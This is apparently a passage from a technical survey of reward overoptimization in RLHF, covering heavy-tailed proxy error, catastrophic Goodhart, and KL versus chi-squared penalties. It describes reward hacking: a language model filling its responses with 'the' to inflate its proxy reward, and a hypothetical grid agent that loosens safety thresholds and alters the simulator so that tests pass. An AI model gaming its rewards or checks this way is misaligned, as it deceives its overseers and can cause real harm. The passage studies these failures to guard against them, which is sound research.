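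Suppose that P(e > t) = t⁻³ for t ≥ 1. This error has mean 1.5 and variance 0.75, and errors above t average 1.5t. With c = 10, the exploited error approaches 15:

| t | P(e > t), reference policy | P(e > t), new policy | KL (nats) | Exploited error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.1 | 1.06 | 14.8 |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 0.01 | 0.15 | 15.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.00001 | 0.0003 | 15.0 |

At the last budget, the small-budget formula σ√(2K), which requires a finite ψ(λ) for some positive λ, would give about 0.02.

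The KL divergence stays small because it averages the logarithm of the density ratio. In the last row, responses with errors above a million become 10¹³ times as likely, but the logarithm of that factor is only 30, and the policy produces such responses only once in 100,000 draws. The chi-squared divergence becomes large because it squares the ratio. Someone who reads 10,000 responses from this policy has a 90% chance of seeing none of these large errors.

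Letting c grow with t removes the ceiling of 15. Kwa and colleagues show this with a Student t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, whose tail also shrinks like t⁻³. They raise the probability of error above t to t⁻⁰·⁸ instead of c/t. In the power-law example, doing this at t = 10¹⁰ yields 150 units of exploited error with a KL divergence of 0.0000005 nats.

### From distributions to language models

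Kwa and colleagues first state the result for distributions on the real line. For any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, any target M and any ε > 0, there is another distribution whose mean is above M and whose KL divergence from the original is below ε.

Their second theorem proves the converse, that under a light-tailed distribution a limit on the divergence also limits the mean, and the shift in the mean goes to zero as the divergence does. Their proof uses the tilted distribution, so it leaves out cases where no tilt has a divergence equal to the full budget K. The change-of-measure bound covers those cases too. A single λ with a finite ψ(λ) is enough to give a finite limit, and choosing smaller values of λ as K shrinks brings the limit to zero.

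The third theorem extends the construction to language models. It relies on two properties of RLHF: a text and the token added to it fully determine the next text, and the reward depends only on the finished text. The proof applies the c/t construction to the proxy reward U and multiplies each response's probability by a factor that depends only on its reward. Responses with equal rewards keep the same relative probabilities, so the KL divergence between the two policies equals the KL divergence between their reward distributions. A model can produce the new distribution over responses one token at a time by giving each next token its conditional probability under that distribution.

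If U is heavy-tailed but the true reward V is light-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high proxy reward and a divergence close to zero. Because the divergence is so small, their true reward can't rise noticeably above the reference policy's. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target. If V is sub-Gaussian with σ_V = 1, a policy with a divergence of 0.0003 nats can change the average true reward by at most 0.024 in either direction, regardless of its proxy reward.

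If the left tail of V is heavy, applying the same construction to −V gives policies with arbitrarily low true reward and almost no KL divergence.

### What independence adds

None of these results requires error and true reward to be independent. Kwa and colleagues also show that optimization succeeds if V and e are independent and light-tailed, V has no upper limit and U has a continuous distribution. The true reward of the best penalised policy then grows without limit as the penalty coefficient β goes to zero.

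Tilting gives a short proof. Under independence, the error doesn't affect the true reward of the proxy-tilted policy, so V is tilted by itself with λ = 1/β, and its average rises towards its largest possible value as β approaches zero. The proof also shows that the theorem requires the exponential moments of both V and e to be finite at every λ, which is a stronger condition than light tails in the usual sense. If both are exponential with mean 1, no best policy exists for β ≤ 1, so β cannot approach zero as the theorem requires.

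Two further theorems replace the KL penalty with a threshold, so the policy draws from π0 until the proxy reward reaches t. In the heavy-tailed case, the error must be subexponential. This is slightly stronger than being heavy-tailed, and it means that when the sum of two independent errors is large, almost always only one of them is large. The tail of V must also be lighter than the error's by more than a factor of t. The average true reward of the accepted responses then returns to the reference policy's level as t grows. In the light-tailed case, P(e > t + 1)/P(e > t) must go to zero as t grows, and the average true reward then grows without limit if V has no upper bound.

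One extra point of true reward lowers the error a response needs to pass the threshold from t to t − 1, and how much this helps depends on the error's distribution. For a standard normal error at t = 10, it makes passing about 15,000 times as likely. For the power-law error, the factor is 1.37 at t = 10 and 1.003 at t = 1,000, so a high threshold hardly selects for true reward. This failure occurs at a large divergence, because a policy that samples until it gets a one-in-a-billion response is 20.7 nats from the reference.

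A simulation of best-of-n shows the same pattern at finite n. Kwa and colleagues drew the true reward V and the error e independently and varied n from 1 to 65,536. V had a standard deviation of 2, and most of the error distributions had a standard deviation of 1. With normal errors, the true reward of the selected sample rose throughout. With lognormal or Student t errors, it generally rose at first and then declined. In five of the six combinations, the decline began at an n of about 100 or 1,000. With errors from the Lévy distribution, which is so heavy-tailed that it has no finite mean, selection never produced a noticeable gain.

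### When error depends on true reward

Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that independence probably fails in practice, and they give a counterexample to one natural way of weakening it, which is to assume only that the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every value of the true reward V. In the counterexample, V is standard normal. The error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 when V is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. They claim that the average true reward of responses with U ≥ t goes to 0 as t grows, which would mean no gain over the reference policy.

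The limit is 1. Without any error, a response would need V ≥ t to score at least t, which is far less likely than a moderate V with a large error. High scores therefore come almost entirely from the noisy interval. Within it, a response with a higher V needs a smaller error to reach t, so the accepted responses concentrate near the upper end. Their average true reward is about 0.57 at t = 10 and 0.96 at t = 100. Optimization raises the average true reward by at most one unit, whereas with independent normal errors it would keep rising.

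Changing the noisy interval to run from −3 to −1 fixes the example and makes the result worse for the optimizer. The same argument then gives a limit of −1, below the reference average of 0. The error is still unbiased and light-tailed at every level of V, but it does harm because it varies most among poor responses.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimization is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They trace the difference to the tail of the error distribution. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that error and goal are independent and find that the relation between them can matter as much as the tail.

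In their light-tailed case, V and e are jointly normal, and the average true reward of responses above a high threshold grows in proportion to the threshold if V varies more than e. This agrees with the earlier result for the proxy tilt, where true reward falls only if ρ < −σ_V/σ_e. Among accepted responses, the correlation between U and V still goes to zero, so a developer who watched only that correlation would think the proxy had failed.

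In the paper's heavy-tailed case, V is exponential with mean 1, and large errors occur mainly when V is close to zero. When the parameters are set so that P(e > t) = t⁻³, the average true reward of responses with U above 100 is about one millionth. If V and the error were independent, it would be near 1. With a lighter power-law tail in this model, the average falls faster as the threshold on U rises, because a large error then requires an even smaller V. The tail of the error determines whether a KL budget gives a finite guarantee, but not what optimization does to the true reward.

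### Exponential tails

Exponential error is the borderline case because its ψ is finite only up to some λ_max. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* places such tails on the sub-Weibull scale, where a tail with parameter θ shrinks at least as fast as exp(−t^θ), up to constants. Normal tails have θ = 2, exponential tails have θ = 1, and heavy tails in this family have θ below 1.

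For a tail of exactly exp(−t^θ), log(1/p) equals t^θ, so the c/t construction costs about c t^(θ−1) nats. With c = 10, it exploits about 10 units or more in each row below:

| P(e > t) | KL at t = 1,000 | KL at t = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| t⁻³ | 0.15 | 0.0003 |
| exp(−√t) | 0.26 | 0.01 |
| exp(−t) | 9.9 | 10.0 |
| exp(−t²) | 10,000 | 10,000,000 |

With an exponential tail, each unit of error requires about λ_max nats of KL, here one, and this rate stays roughly constant further out in the tail. The change-of-measure bound still holds if λ is restricted to values where ψ is finite, and it still goes to zero as K does.

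A penalty is less reliable than a cap here. Let λ_max now refer to the proxy reward U. If β is below 1/λ_max, the penalised objective is unbounded, because a policy can keep raising its expected reward by moving probability into the far tail. Each extra unit of reward there adds λ_max nats of KL, which increases the penalty by βλ_max, less than the unit gained. If β is above 1/λ_max, the objective is bounded. For a heavy-tailed proxy λ_max is zero, so no finite β bounds the objective.

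### Objections

Kwa and colleagues accept that an error over finitely many outputs cannot strictly be heavy-tailed. They call an error effectively heavy-tailed if it takes large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over its range. In the power-law example, even if no error can exceed one million, a policy can still exploit 15 units of error with a KL divergence of 0.00065 nats. It does so by producing outputs with errors between 500,000 and 1,000,000 with probability 0.000023. Because the error has a maximum, the exploited error eventually falls to zero as the KL budget shrinks, but only at budgets too small to be of practical use.

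A more serious objection is that the existence of a bad policy doesn't show that training will find it. Kwa and colleagues concede that the low-divergence policies are only one of many families with high proxy rewards. They think that under an ordinary KL penalty, the proxy reward and the divergence are more likely to both grow without limit, in which case the true reward might grow too.

They reply with cases where the bad policies are hard to avoid. Suppose a developer passes the average proxy reward through a bounded function, such as a sigmoid, and then subtracts the KL divergence. With a heavy-tailed proxy, policies can get arbitrarily close to the function's maximum by sending the reward to infinity and the divergence to zero. Any policy within ε of this maximum must have a divergence of at most ε. If the true reward V is light-tailed, every near-optimal policy therefore has almost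 the same true reward as the reference.

For a KL cap, their argument is less formal. They imagine a model that can adjust the quality of its ordinary responses and the frequency and severity of its exploits. Once the proxy reward is large, the model gains more by giving up some quality to make the exploits more severe than by giving up frequency. The power-law example supports this argument. With 0.15 nats, a policy can exploit 15 units of error by targeting responses with errors above 1,000, or about 6,400 units by targeting those with errors above a million. Using the same budget to improve quality could raise a sub-Gaussian V with σ_V = 1 by at most 0.55.

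Training would still have to find those errors. The reference policy gives an error above 1,000 only once in a billion draws, and an algorithm that learns from its own samples would probably never sample one unless smaller errors led towards it. Kwa and colleagues built such a path in an experiment with Pythia 1B, a small open language model. They used a reward model as the true reward and added a heavy-tailed error based on how often the word "the" appeared. Training adjusted the KL penalty towards a target of 0.5 and did not clip rewards. Midway through, the model wrote reasonable text with more instances of "the" than usual. Later its responses were mostly that word, and the proxy reward passed one billion. This shows that standard training can follow a smooth path into a heavy tail, but not that it would find isolated errors. Kwa and colleagues caution that the result depends on the training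 settings.

The effect of a proxy error on training depends on more than its size. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) studies policy-gradient training, which adjusts a model towards responses that score above average. If a bad response has a proxy reward above the initial average but below that of the best response, it can keep the policy nearby and slow the rise in true reward. No bound on exploited error describes this slowdown, because it depends on the path that training takes.

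The simplest remedy is to clip the proxy reward to a fixed range, since Kwa and colleagues agree that a bounded or light-tailed proxy prevents catastrophic Goodhart. Their own tests of open reward models were consistent with light tails. They also note that changing the reward can be harmless, as in Atari games, where researchers routinely clip changes in score to between −1 and 1. They are more cautious about goals with real extremes, such as the trading profits mentioned earlier. Suppose a strategy gains 1 in 99.9% of trades and loses 10,000 in the rest. Its average profit is about −9, but if each result is clipped to between −1 and 1, its average reward is 0.998, close to the maximum, so a light-tailed proxy can still favor a ruinous strategy.

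### Catastrophe without heavy tails

A strong enough optimizer can still cause disaster when both rewards are bounded. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider an agent that knows its environment and maximises a proxy over a very large set of possible outcomes, where the true reward always lies between −1 and 1. In one example, an agent maintains the software of a power grid, and its proxy is based on outages and simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. The proxy improves while the risk of a serious blackout rises.

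Their main theorem concerns how much information about the true reward the proxy must contain to be safe. Let v be the lowest acceptable average true reward, and let b be a baseline slightly above what an agent would achieve by optimizing an unrelated goal. Let a be the highest probability, averaged over environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any one chosen outcome. If the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, the information needed is at least

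(1/a) × (v log(v/b) + (1 − v) log((1 − v)/(1 − b)))

The factor in brackets is the two-outcome KL divergence. The factor 1/a appears because a safe outcome may be impossible, so the proxy has to identify many alternatives.

The formula gives large numbers only for extreme inputs, although Marklund and colleagues conclude that the requirement is prohibitive. With v = 0.5, b = 0.01 and a = one in a million, it gives 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes, which is less than many preference datasets contain. They reach their much larger estimate by supposing that describing one outcome might take terabytes. But the formula depends on how rare safe outcomes are, and identifying a safe outcome can take far fewer bits than describing it in full. Independence raises the requirement because it prevents the proxy from generalizing. A second theorem lets outcomes within a group share the same reward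 and replaces a with the probability of reaching a whole group.

The agent in this theorem has no KL budget. With a budget of K nats, the earlier limit for bounded variables applies. Since V spans an interval of length 2, its average can fall by at most √(2K), so a loss of 0.5 takes at least 0.125 nats. Marklund and colleagues also prove a positive result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. If policies that look equally good in advance sometimes differ in true reward, then however few bits the designer can communicate, some proxy with a strong enough KL penalty achieves a higher true reward than the best uninformed policy. This result guarantees only that a suitable proxy exists, so a given reward model may not be one. It is closely related to the earlier covariance condition for true reward to rise at the start of a tilt.

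The word "catastrophic" also means different things in the two lines of work. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that a catastrophe must at least leave people worse off than if nobody had deployed the agent. They measure its degree by how far performance falls from that baseline towards the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences. A robot that knocks over a vase falls only slightly below the baseline. By this standard, catastrophic Goodhart need not be a catastrophe, since the policy may have the same true reward as the reference and simply gain nothing from training. It becomes one if the exploited responses are destructive enough, which requires a long left tail in V as well as a long right tail in U.

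## Bounds that need only a few finite moments

When the error is heavy-tailed, no KL budget limits the exploited error, but the variance can still be finite. In the power-law example, where P(e > t) = t⁻³, the variance is 0.75. A finite variance is enough to limit the exploited error if the developer caps the chi-squared divergence instead of the KL divergence.

### The chi-squared bound

Write w for the density ratio π/π0. Its average under the reference policy is 1, and the chi-squared divergence is its variance:

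χ²(π‖π0) = E_π0[(w − 1)²] = E_π[w] − 1

Large density ratios therefore raise χ² far more than they raise the KL divergence, which averages log w. By Jensen's inequality, KL(π‖π0) ≤ log(1 + χ²(π‖π0)), so a cap on χ² also caps the KL divergence, though the converse is false.

Weighting by w turns an average under π0 into an average under π, so

exploited error = E_π0[(w − 1)(e − E_π0[e])]

This is the covariance of w and e under the reference policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a covariance is at most the product of the two standard deviations, which gives

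exploited error ≤ √(χ²(π‖π0) × Var_π0(e))

In the first three-response example, the error has variance 0.54. Policy P has a χ² of 1.57, so the limit is 0.92, and it exploits 0.90. Policy Q exploits 0.45. Its χ² of 1.10 gives a limit of 0.77, while its KL divergence gives a limit of 0.92.

Equality requires w − 1 to be proportional to the centred error, so the worst policy is

π(y) = π0(y) (1 + c(e(y) − E_π0[e]))

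for some positive c. This tilt is linear, whereas the worst policy under a KL cap tilts exponentially. It is a valid policy as long as no probability becomes negative. For the power-law error this holds up to χ² = 3, so the limit is exact there, and at χ² = 1 the worst policy exploits 0.87.

The policies that defeated the KL budget raise the probability of an error above t from t⁻³ to c/t. Their χ² is about (c/t)²/t⁻³ = c²t, which grows with t while their KL divergence vanishes:

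| t | KL, c = 10 | χ², c = 10 | Exploited error, c = 10 | Exploited error if χ² = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.06 | 10,000 | 14.8 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | 0.15 | 100,000 | 15.0 | 0.05 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003 | 100,000,000 | 15.0 | 0.0015 |

With χ² capped at 1, such a policy exploits less the further out in the tail it aims.

For the failure that the reference policy produces once in a million responses, the same cap lets a policy raise the probability to about 0.1%, whereas one nat of KL allowed 9.5%.

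### Other moments and Rényi divergences

Hölder's inequality generalises Cauchy–Schwarz to other moments. For any p > 1, let q = p/(p − 1). Then

exploited error ≤ (E_π0|w − 1|^q)^(1/q) × (E_π0|e − E_π0[e]|^p)^(1/p)

With p = q = 2, this is the chi-squared bound. A smaller p lets the error have fewer finite moments but requires a bound on a higher moment of the policy's density ratio. For example, if the error's moments are finite only up to order 1.5, the third moment of the density ratio must be bounded.

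A similar bound uses the Rényi divergence of order α,

D_α(π‖π0) = (1/(α − 1)) log E_π0[w^α]

which approaches the KL divergence as α approaches 1 and equals log(1 + χ²) at α = 2. Applying Hölder's inequality to w instead of w − 1, and ignoring errors below the mean, gives

exploited error ≤ exp(D_q(π‖π0)/p) × (E_π0[max(e − E_π0[e], 0)^p])^(1/p)

This version needs only the right tail of the error, but it stays positive even when the two policies are identical, so the first version is better for small changes. As p approaches 1, the exponential factor approaches the largest density ratio. Therefore, if a policy makes no response more than M times as likely as π0 does, it can exploit at most M times the average of max(e − E_π0[e], 0) under π0. This average is finite whenever the error has a finite mean.

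The power-law example shows that the exponents cannot be improved much. Responses with errors above t have a density ratio of about ct², so they contribute about c^α t^(2α−3) to E_π0[w^α]. As t grows, this contribution grows without limit if α is above 1.5, but vanishes if α is below 1.5, so that D_α goes to zero as the KL divergence does. Hölder's inequality gives the same threshold, because this error has a finite p-th moment for every p below 3, and p = 3 corresponds to q = 1.5.

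For a general tail t^(−k) with k > 1, the threshold for α is k/(k − 1). If the tail is t^(−1.5), the variance is infinite and a χ² cap fails too, but a cap on any D_α with α above 3 works.

Rényi divergences also appear in extensions of the Donsker–Varadhan formula, but those still need exponential moments. Mroueh quotes one from *Variational Representations and Neural Network Estimation of Rényi Divergences*. For α > 1 and any function h with finite exponential moments, it implies

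(1/(α − 1)) log E_π[exp((α − 1)h)] ≤ D_α(π‖π0)/α + (1/α) log E_π0[exp(αh)]

Put h = (λ/α)(e − E_π0[e]) and apply Jensen's inequality on the left. The result is

exploited error ≤ (D_α(π‖π0) + ψ(λ))/λ

This is the ordinary change-of-measure bound with the KL divergence replaced by D_α, which is at least as large when α > 1. It is therefore a weaker bound on the average error, and it is still infinite for heavy-tailed error. Its advantage is that the inequality obtained before applying Jensen's inequality also bounds an exponential moment of the error under the tuned policy.

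For α between 0 and 1, Mroueh assumes that the reward is sub-Gaussian under both policies, with parameter σ_π under the tuned policy and σ under the reference, and derives

reward gain ≤ √(2((1 − α)σ_π² + ασ²) D_α(π‖π0)/α)

This can be tighter than σ√(2 KL) when σ_π is small. Constraining D_α instead of the KL divergence, which he suggests may lower the ceiling on reward, cannot do so at the same numerical budget. When α < 1, D_α is at most the KL divergence, so the D_α constraint permits every policy that the KL constraint permits.

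### The best of n draws

For best-of-n, the density ratio at percentile u is n u^(n−1). The average of its square is n²/(2n − 1), and subtracting 1 gives

χ² = (n − 1)²/(2n − 1)

Mroueh proves that this formula remains an upper bound when different responses share a reward, under the same condition as for the KL formula. The exploited error of best-of-n is therefore at most

σ(n − 1)/√(2n − 1)

where σ is now the standard deviation of e under the reference policy. If every response has the same true reward, selecting on the proxy selects the largest error. The formula then bounds how far the expected maximum of n independent draws can exceed the mean, for any distribution with a finite variance. Statisticians usually credit this result to Gumbel and to Hartley and David, who published it in 1954.

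It grows like √(n/2), much faster than the sub-Gaussian limit of σ√(2 log n). The table gives both limits and two actual expected maxima, in standard deviations above the mean:

| n | Finite-variance limit | √(2 log n) | Normal error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.13 | 1.67 | 1.03 | 0.82 |
| 16 | 2.69 | 2.35 | 1.77 | 2.24 |
| 100 | 7.02 | 3.03 | 2.51 | 5.53 |
| 1,000 | 22.3 | 3.72 | 3.24 | 13.9 |

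At n = 100, the power-law error is well above the sub-Gaussian limit, so a developer who wrongly assumed light tails would underestimate the risk by almost half. A different distribution attains the finite-variance limit at each n. If the error has a finite p-th moment, Hölder's inequality gives a limit that grows like n^(1/p). The power-law error has finite moments of every order below 3, and its maximum grows like n^(1/3).

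### A guarantee from correlation

The error e = U − V makes sense only if the two rewards share a scale. A traffic controller's proxy might be average speed while its true reward is total commuting time. The main theorem of *Correlated Proxies* avoids the problem by using the correlation r between U and V under the reference policy. Provided that r is positive,

(true gain)/σ_V ≥ (1/r) × [(proxy gain)/σ_U − √((1 − r²) χ²(π‖π0))]

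where σ_U and σ_V are standard deviations under π0. The proof applies Cauchy–Schwarz to U/σ_U − rV/σ_V in place of e. This quantity has variance 1 − r².

The earlier example in which true reward rises and then falls, with reference probabilities 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01, has r = 0.80. For policies tilted by the proxy, the table compares this guarantee with the one that subtracts the largest error exploitable at each policy's KL divergence:

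| λ | χ² | Actual change in true reward | Guarantee from correlation and χ² | Guarantee from KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.18 | at least 0.13 | at least 0.01 |
| 1.58 | 1.38 | 0.22 | at least 0.19 | at least −0.07 |
| 2 | 3.04 | 0.19 | at least 0.17 | at least −0.15 |
| 3 | 14.7 | −0.11 | at least −0.11 | at least −0.45 |

The correlation guarantee is close to the true value throughout. The KL guarantee is looser because it must also cover a policy that uses its whole KL budget on the single bad response, and the measured χ² rules out such a policy.

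The theorem also suggests optimizing the proxy gain minus σ_U√(1 − r²) √χ². The reference policy scores zero on this objective, so the policy that maximizes it scores at least zero, and its true reward cannot be lower than the reference policy's.

The best policy may also be the reference policy. For every r between 0 and 1, *Correlated Proxies* gives a one-step problem in which some policy would raise both rewards, yet the guarantee never exceeds zero. In these problems, the agent has a real choice in only one state, between two actions. The rest of the variation in U is between states, which the agent does not choose. If we subtract each state's average from both rewards, as we did earlier for prompts, U and V become perfectly correlated and the guarantee becomes exact.

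The same adjustment helps in RLHF. If the centred rewards have any positive correlation and the proxy is bounded below on each prompt, a slight linear tilt by U makes the guarantee positive, because the tilt's proxy gain, σ_U√χ², exceeds the penalty.

### Tests in five environments

In environments with many steps, an agent's actions also affect which states it reaches. The theorem therefore uses the occupancy measure, the distribution of states and actions that the agent visits over time. Standard RLHF penalises differences between action distributions instead. *Correlated Proxies* compares both choices, each with KL and χ², in five environments:

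- Traffic control, with average speed as the proxy for short commutes.
- Pandemic policy, with a proxy that omits the political cost of some decisions.
- Glucose control for diabetics, with a proxy that puts the cost of insulin first.
- RLHF, with a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward.
- A small grid world in which a robot waters tomatoes but can stand in a sprinkler, where every plant looks watered.

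The table gives median true reward over five training runs at the best penalty coefficient. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | RLHF | Grid world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL, actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
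| χ², actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL, state-action occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| χ², state-action occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |

Moving the penalty from actions to state-action occupancy improves the result in all four multi-step environments, with either divergence. Replacing KL with χ² also helps in all four if the penalty covers state-action occupancy, but with action penalties it slightly lowers the median in three of them. For glucose control, moving from actions to state-action occupancy improves the KL result by about 24,500, and then replacing KL with χ² adds only 1,300. In the other three environments, replacing KL with χ² adds more than moving to occupancy does, most clearly in the grid world (2.31 against 0.53). When the penalty covers only the states visited, KL has a higher median than χ² in traffic (−1.34 against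 −2.18) and in the pandemic (−10.24 against −10.68), although the KL traffic runs varied enormously.

In RLHF, the advantage of χ² over KL is 0.13, but the KL runs have a standard deviation of 0.27, so five runs are too few to tell whether the advantage is real. The comparison also chooses each coefficient using the true reward, which a developer would not have.

Small changes in actions can build up over time. Suppose an agent leaves a good state with a small probability at each step, and tuning doubles that probability. As the horizon lengthens and the leaving probability shrinks correspondingly, the average divergence per step goes to zero, but the agent spends a substantially larger share of its time in the bad state. *Correlated Proxies* uses this construction to prove that almost every penalty on action distributions fails to rule out a loss of true reward.

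The proof relies on averaging the KL divergence over steps. The sum over steps does not vanish in the construction. For a language model, the KL divergence between whole responses is a sum over tokens, and the distinction between actions and occupancy disappears.

### Chi-squared preference optimization

Developers often have only a fixed set of human comparisons. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on these without a separate reward model, by treating β log w as the policy's implied reward. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) replace log w with w + log w in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*. This change means that their algorithm, χ²-preference optimization (χPO), adds a χ² penalty to the usual KL penalty.

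Their guarantee depends on a coverage coefficient, which measures how well the reference policy's responses represent those of some comparison policy π*:

C(π*) = E_π*[π*/π0] = 1 + χ²(π*‖π0)

Suppose the comparisons follow a standard preference model with a true reward between 0 and R, and that one of N candidate policies is optimal for the penalised objective. If B limits the differences in implied reward, then with M comparisons, a suitable β and probability at least 1 − δ, the trained policy falls short of π* in true reward by at most a constant times

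B exp(2R) √(C(π*) log(N/δ)/M)

The bound depends only on the coverage of π*, whereas a guarantee for DPO has to depend on the worst-covered policy that training might choose. When π* = π0, the coverage coefficient is 1, so with enough data the trained policy is never much worse than the reference. The formula is more useful for its rate than for its numerical value, because exp(2R) grows from 7.4 at R = 1 to about 22,000 at R = 5. Huang and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can achieve a guarantee that depends only on the coverage of π* for general preferences, which need not come from any reward.

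The mechanism behind the proof is simple. In the notation used here, the exploited error is at most σ_e√χ², where σ_e is the standard deviation of the error under π0. A penalty subtracts βχ², and for every value of χ²

σ_e√χ² − βχ² ≤ σ_e²/(4β)

The policy that maximises the penalised proxy therefore loses at most σ_e²/(4β) of true reward, however far it moves from the reference. A KL penalty gives a similar limit, σ²/(2β), but only if the error is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ.

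Huang and colleagues argue that KL regularization is too weak because it allows very large density ratios. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the best KL-penalised policy can make a response up to 22,000 times as likely as it is under the reference policy, while the mixed penalty limits this factor to 11.

They illustrate this with four responses. The reference policy gives a safe response, worth 0.5, half the time. Two rare responses each have probability 1/(2M), and one is worth 1 while the other is worth 0. The fourth response is also worth 0. The data may well contain neither rare response, so the learned reward can confuse them and assign 1 to the worthless one. For M = 100, the results are:

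| Policy | Probability of the safe response | Probability of the overrated response | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.50 | 0.005 | 0.26 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Mixed penalty, β = 0.1 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.47 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| Mixed penalty, β = 0.07 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.48 |

With β = 1/log M, the KL-penalised policy in this example falls short of the safe response by only about 1/√M, the same rate as their guarantee for χPO. Their claim that no β gives DPO comparable performance in this example is therefore too strong. They use a more elaborate construction to support the claim for every β. The mixed penalty still does better in the simpler example at its best β, with a loss of 0.02 instead of 0.08.

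In their experiments, a 1-billion-parameter model learned to summarise Reddit posts, and GPT-4o compared its summaries with a baseline. The win rates in percent were:

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

χPO is much more forgiving of a small β or prolonged training. But at the same β it has the stronger penalty and stays closer to the reference policy, so the rows don't compare equal amounts of regularization. The best results, 56.5 and 55.8, differ by less than their standard errors. This agrees with the RLHF test in *Correlated Proxies*, where χ² also had little advantage once each method had its best coefficient.

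### What a chi-squared cap costs

Because KL ≤ log(1 + χ²), a policy with a KL divergence of 10 nats has a χ² of at least 22,000. The chi-squared bound then allows at least 148 standard deviations of exploited error, while the KL bound allows 4.5 if the error is normal. Capping χ² at 1 keeps the KL divergence below 0.7 nats.

Long responses make this worse. If every token has the same χ² given the text before it, 1 + χ² for the whole response is the product of the per-token values of 1 + χ². A χ² of 0.02 per token, which corresponds to a KL divergence of roughly 0.01 nats, grows to about 20,000 over 500 tokens, while the KL divergence grows to only about 5 nats.

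The cap also blocks useful changes. If the reference policy finds a correct proof once in a million attempts, raising its success rate to 10% takes a KL divergence of 1.06 nats but a χ² of 10,000. The power-law policy at t = 100 has the same figures, so no cap could permit one change and block the other.

Estimating χ² from samples is unreliable because rare, very large density ratios dominate the average. The power-law policy at t = 1,000,000 has a χ² of 100 million, nearly all of it from the responses with large errors. A sample of 10,000 responses will probably contain none of these, so the estimate would be close to zero and a developer relying on it would approve a policy that the cap should exclude. For multi-step environments, *Correlated Proxies* trains a second network to estimate log density ratios and then exponentiates them, so an error of 2 in the logarithm changes the ratio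 by a factor of 7.4.

Limiting the density ratio by construction is safer. Best-of-n does this, since it makes no response more than n times as likely. The best policy under a pure χ² penalty does too. Its density ratio w is linear in U wherever w is positive, and never exceeds 1 + R/(2β) if the proxy spans an interval of length R. A developer who knows the normalising constant can sample from this policy without training, by drawing from π0 and accepting each response with probability proportional to w. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, this takes an average of at most 6 draws per accepted response.

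A limit on distance from the reference policy may also be the wrong kind of limit. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, argue that the responses close to that policy are not the same as those the reward model can score reliably. They trained the reward model to predict both the reward and the next token in its training data, which let them identify tokens that the data did not support. When responses contained only supported tokens, the proxy agreed with a larger "gold" model on 75.9% of comparisons with the initial policy's responses, compared with 58.1% when responses contained unsupported tokens.

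Their algorithm penalises unsupported tokens and leaves the values of supported ones unchanged. Policies trained with it kept gaining gold reward at KL divergences where policies trained with a KL penalty had already begun to overoptimise. They did not test a χ² penalty, but their objection applies to it too, since χ² divergence also measures distance from the reference policy.

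## How an average KL budget concentrates on a few prompts

In most training, the KL budget is an average over prompts, so a policy can move far from the reference policy on some prompts if it stays close on the others. *Multi-Task GRPO* (2026) uses a typical objective, which averages the KL divergence over prompts and applies one penalty coefficient β to all of them. Mroueh caps the same average. Because the distribution of prompts is fixed, a policy that exploits error can vary only how its budget is divided among them.

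### One λ for every prompt

For a prompt x, let K_x be the KL divergence between the two policies' responses to x. Let ψ_x be the log moment-generating function of the error on that prompt, centred on the prompt's own average under π0. The change-of-measure inequality holds on each prompt separately:

λ × (exploited error on x) ≤ K_x + ψ_x(λ)

Use the same λ for every prompt and average over prompts, writing E_x for this average. If the average KL divergence is at most K, then

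average exploited error ≤ (K + E_x[ψ_x(λ)])/λ

Equality holds on a prompt exactly when the policy is tilted by the error at scale λ. A policy that uses the same λ on every prompt, chosen so that the average divergence is K, therefore attains the bound, and no other division of the budget across prompts exploits more error.

λ must be the same on every prompt. The slope of each prompt's tradeoff curve is 1/λ, so one more nat of divergence adds about 1/λ units of error. If two prompts had different values of λ, the policy could exploit more error by moving some divergence to the prompt with the smaller λ. Mroueh's solution for the reward-maximising policy has the same form, with a single multiplier set by the average budget.

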